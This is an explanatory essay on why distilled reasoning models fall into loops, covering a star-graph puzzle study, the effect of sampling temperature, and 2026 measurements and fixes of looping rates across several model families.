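With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the student gives 0.30 to going back and 0.14 to each of the five forward steps. Moving forward has a total probability of 70%, but no single forward step is as likely as going back. Greedy decoding therefore goes back, reaches the same point and goes back again. Three indistinguishable forward steps would be enough to cause this loop, since each would get 0.23.

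Pipis and colleagues tested whether a transformer behaves this way by training one with about 85 million parameters on puzzles about star-shaped graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a central node, and five paths lead from the center to five endpoints. The model has to write a walk from the start to the endpoint named as the goal. Only the choice at the center is hard, because every other node has a single way forward. At each node, the training walks moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3.

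Under greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the center. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of puzzles, although picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. With shorter paths, the model learned to make the right choice at the center, and the loops disappeared. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers fixed an error in training and retrained the puzzle models.)

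A reasoning chain from the smaller OpenThinker3 model looks similar. In the problem, twelve letters are randomly grouped into six pairs, and each pair is put in alphabetical order to form a word. The six words are then sorted, and the model had to find the probability that the last one contains G. It counted the pairings correctly, but then kept explaining that each word is a sorted pair and eventually repeated one sentence endlessly.

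Pipis and colleagues cut the chain just before the final loop and had both student and teacher continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, as judge, found a key insight in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. Under greedy decoding, the student looped again in all five attempts and the teacher in none.

### Why the same mistake comes back

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, each training walk follows one of the five paths, picked at random, to its end. If the endpoint is wrong, the walk returns to the start and again takes a random path. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2 every time. The trained model is slightly off, giving perhaps 0.23 to one path and 0.18 to another.

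These small errors persist from one visit to the next. The situation at the center is nearly the same each time, so the network computes nearly the same probabilities, and the path that was slightly more probable before is usually more probable again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable path, so it usually repeats its earlier choice. On average, the model took its most visited path about 12 times, and it solved 44% of the puzzles. If the errors changed at random between visits, they would do little harm, because greedy decoding would keep trying different paths. The chance of missing the goal 12 times in a row would then be only about 7%.

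To test whether the model prefers a path because it has just taken it (ordinary self-reinforcement), Pipis and colleagues compared the model's two most probable choices on consecutive visits. The top choice was the same 80% of the time and the second choice 60% of the time, whereas independent errors would give about 20% for each. Self-reinforcement cannot explain why the second choice persists, because greedy decoding never takes it.

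A further variant shows how a model can return to a mistake even if its teacher strongly prefers the right answer. Of ten paths, the teacher takes the correct one with a probability of 0.5, each of four wrong ones with a probability of 0.125, and the other five never. If the student cannot tell the paths apart until it has tried one, then after a failed attempt it can identify that path as one of the teacher's four wrong ones and gives it the matching probability of 0.125. The remaining 0.875 is spread over the other nine paths, or about 0.097 each, so the failed path is now the most probable single choice. Greedy decoding solved only 15% of the puzzles in this variant.

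The smaller OpenThinker3 model did something similar with a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made an algebra mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times.

When the puzzle's training walks were slightly more likely to take untried paths, the model never revisited a path under greedy decoding and solved every puzzle. Developers might similarly reduce looping by selecting or editing teachers' chains so that a new approach follows a failure.

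### What a higher temperature does and does not repair

Sampling at a higher temperature makes the model choose less likely steps more often. In the example with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.14, the student goes back every time under greedy decoding, 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. Loops also largely disappeared in the real models at higher temperatures, which is why developers often advise users to avoid low temperatures.

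But a temperature of 1 only reproduces the probabilities the student has learned, including any errors. Pipis and colleagues tested this with walks that sometimes explored wrong paths. At the center, these walks took the right path with a probability of 0.5, a wrong one with 0.2 and the way back with 0.3. A student that cannot tell the paths apart gives the right one a probability of only 0.14, so it would need about seven visits to the center, on average, to choose it, compared with two for the teacher. At a temperature of 1, the trained model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect student, and it solved 72% of the puzzles within the length limit.

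In the puzzle where the model's errors were small but persistent, however, it solved about 99% of the puzzles at a temperature of 1. Its walks averaged 29.6 steps, close to the teacher's 29.9. Raising the temperature therefore works well when errors are small but poorly when they are large. The OpenThinker3 models seem to have large errors, because at high temperatures they rarely looped but still wrote much longer chains than their teacher.

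Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle is far simpler than real reasoning. Each node in the puzzle offers a short list of moves, whereas a model can express one step of a proof in countless ways, so nobody can directly read off the probability of "going back" in a real chain. Several causes may also act together. When the researchers cut the divisibility chain at a later loop, after the student had already repeated itself many times, the teacher got stuck too in all five greedy continuations. Repetitive text can apparently cause looping even in a model that would not have produced that text itself.

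A very small amount of repetitive training text may be enough to make loops self-reinforcing and hard to leave. In the risk-aversion version of the puzzle with exploration, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant during a loop. When one training walk in 1,000 did nothing but loop, that probability rose toward 1 as the loop continued.

### Loop rates in models of 2026

Developers' reports show that looping remained a problem in 2026, especially in small models, but that training can remove most of it. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-centered models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Their developers measured looping after each stage of training, using about 9,200 chains per model at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.6.

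| Parameters (billions) | Before fine-tuning on example answers | After fine-tuning | After a targeted fix | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Looping rose in every model after fine-tuning on example answers, about half of which, by length, consisted of reasoning. This fits the idea that models pick up loops by imitating chains of thought. (The rates are not comparable with those of Pipis and colleagues, because here four repetitions in a row could count as a loop.)

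Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a fix. The developer samples reasoning chains from the model at low temperatures and finds the token that begins the first repetition in each loop. Further training then makes that token less likely than alternatives that already had a reasonable probability at that point, while keeping the model's other predictions nearly constant. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, this cut looping under greedy decoding from 22.9% to 1%.

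Test scores also rose, although the training taught the model nothing new about mathematics or code. The model evidently already had some of the knowledge it needed for the answers, but loops had kept it from using that knowledge. Liquid AI also found that, once the loops were gone, its models scored better near temperature 0 than at 1. A high temperature may therefore have seemed to help reasoning mostly because it helped models avoid loops.

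Restart words such as "Wait" begin fewer loops than people often assume. In an early version of a Liquid AI model with 2.6 billion parameters, "the" began 11.4% of loops, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%. Liquid AI nevertheless added a reward that discourages overuse of restart words for another model, described in its *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may also reduce loops, because a looping chain of thought never reaches an answer. It lowered the looping rate in all six Jais models, though the fix had already removed most loops. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, the rate fell from 4.3% to 0.4% during reinforcement learning, but the company had added an explicit penalty for repetition. In the Phi-4 models, a light round of reinforcement learning made no difference.

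Larger recent models still repeat themselves occasionally. *One Byte, One Token* reports that Qwen3.8-27B did so in two of ten attempts at a long task in Chinese, and in none of three other attempts. (At a true rate of 20%, three attempts would show no repetition about half the time, so small tests easily miss the problem.)

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a related fault, "answer thrashing". According to a summary titled *Answer Thrashing* (2026), the model repeatedly wrote "81.0 mW" although its reasoning had led to 405 or 810, but it eventually recovered in most such cases.

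### Chains that rephrase the same doubt

A chain can also repeat itself in different words. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of looping chains into 200 groups by the model's internal representation of them. Before the verbatim loop began, the chains were already cycling through the same few groups, though the wording still varied. A detector based on these representations caught 64% to 76% of loops, typically more than 1,300 tokens before the verbatim repetition. It also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal chains, so in a model that rarely loops, most alarms would be false.

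Some chains never settle into a verbatim loop. *One Byte, One Token* examined cases where its byte-based models kept writing until they hit the length limit. About half were verbatim loops. In the other half, the model kept reconsidering the problem with almost no repeated text. Lazaridis and colleagues call this second behavior "doom looping", but Liquid AI uses that term for verbatim loops.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measures circling by content instead of wording, as the share of failed AIME chains that repeatedly resumed from a step the model had rejected. For the distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share was 83% under greedy decoding and 48% under top-p sampling. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the shares were 52% and 38%. Random sampling reduces this circling less than it reduces verbatim loops, perhaps because it changes the words more easily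 than the plan.

The same fault occurs in agents, which are models that act through software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) calls reasoning "stagnant" if two consecutive steps share more than 75% of their words. One tested model failed mainly in this way, returning to a plan that had not worked.

A verbatim loop flattens the vocabulary growth curve, but a chain of thought that keeps rephrasing one doubt would still add a few new words. Suppose it has 1,000 types (distinct words) after 5,000 words and then adds one new type every 200 words. By 25,000 words it would have 1,100 types, whereas Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.6 gives about 2,630.

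Loops of digits might not appear in the vocabulary growth curve, because an endless decimal counts as a single running word and some researchers remove numbers before counting.

None of these studies plots vocabulary growth in chains of thought, and a human standard would be hard to find because people rarely write down every false start. Restating and checking steps lowers the curve even in successful chains. A distilled model would be better compared with its teacher. At a temperature of 1, verbatim loops are rare in both, but the student's chains are longer. If the extra text is mostly restated ideas, the student's curve should fall below the teacher's on the same problems, even after every looping chain is removed.
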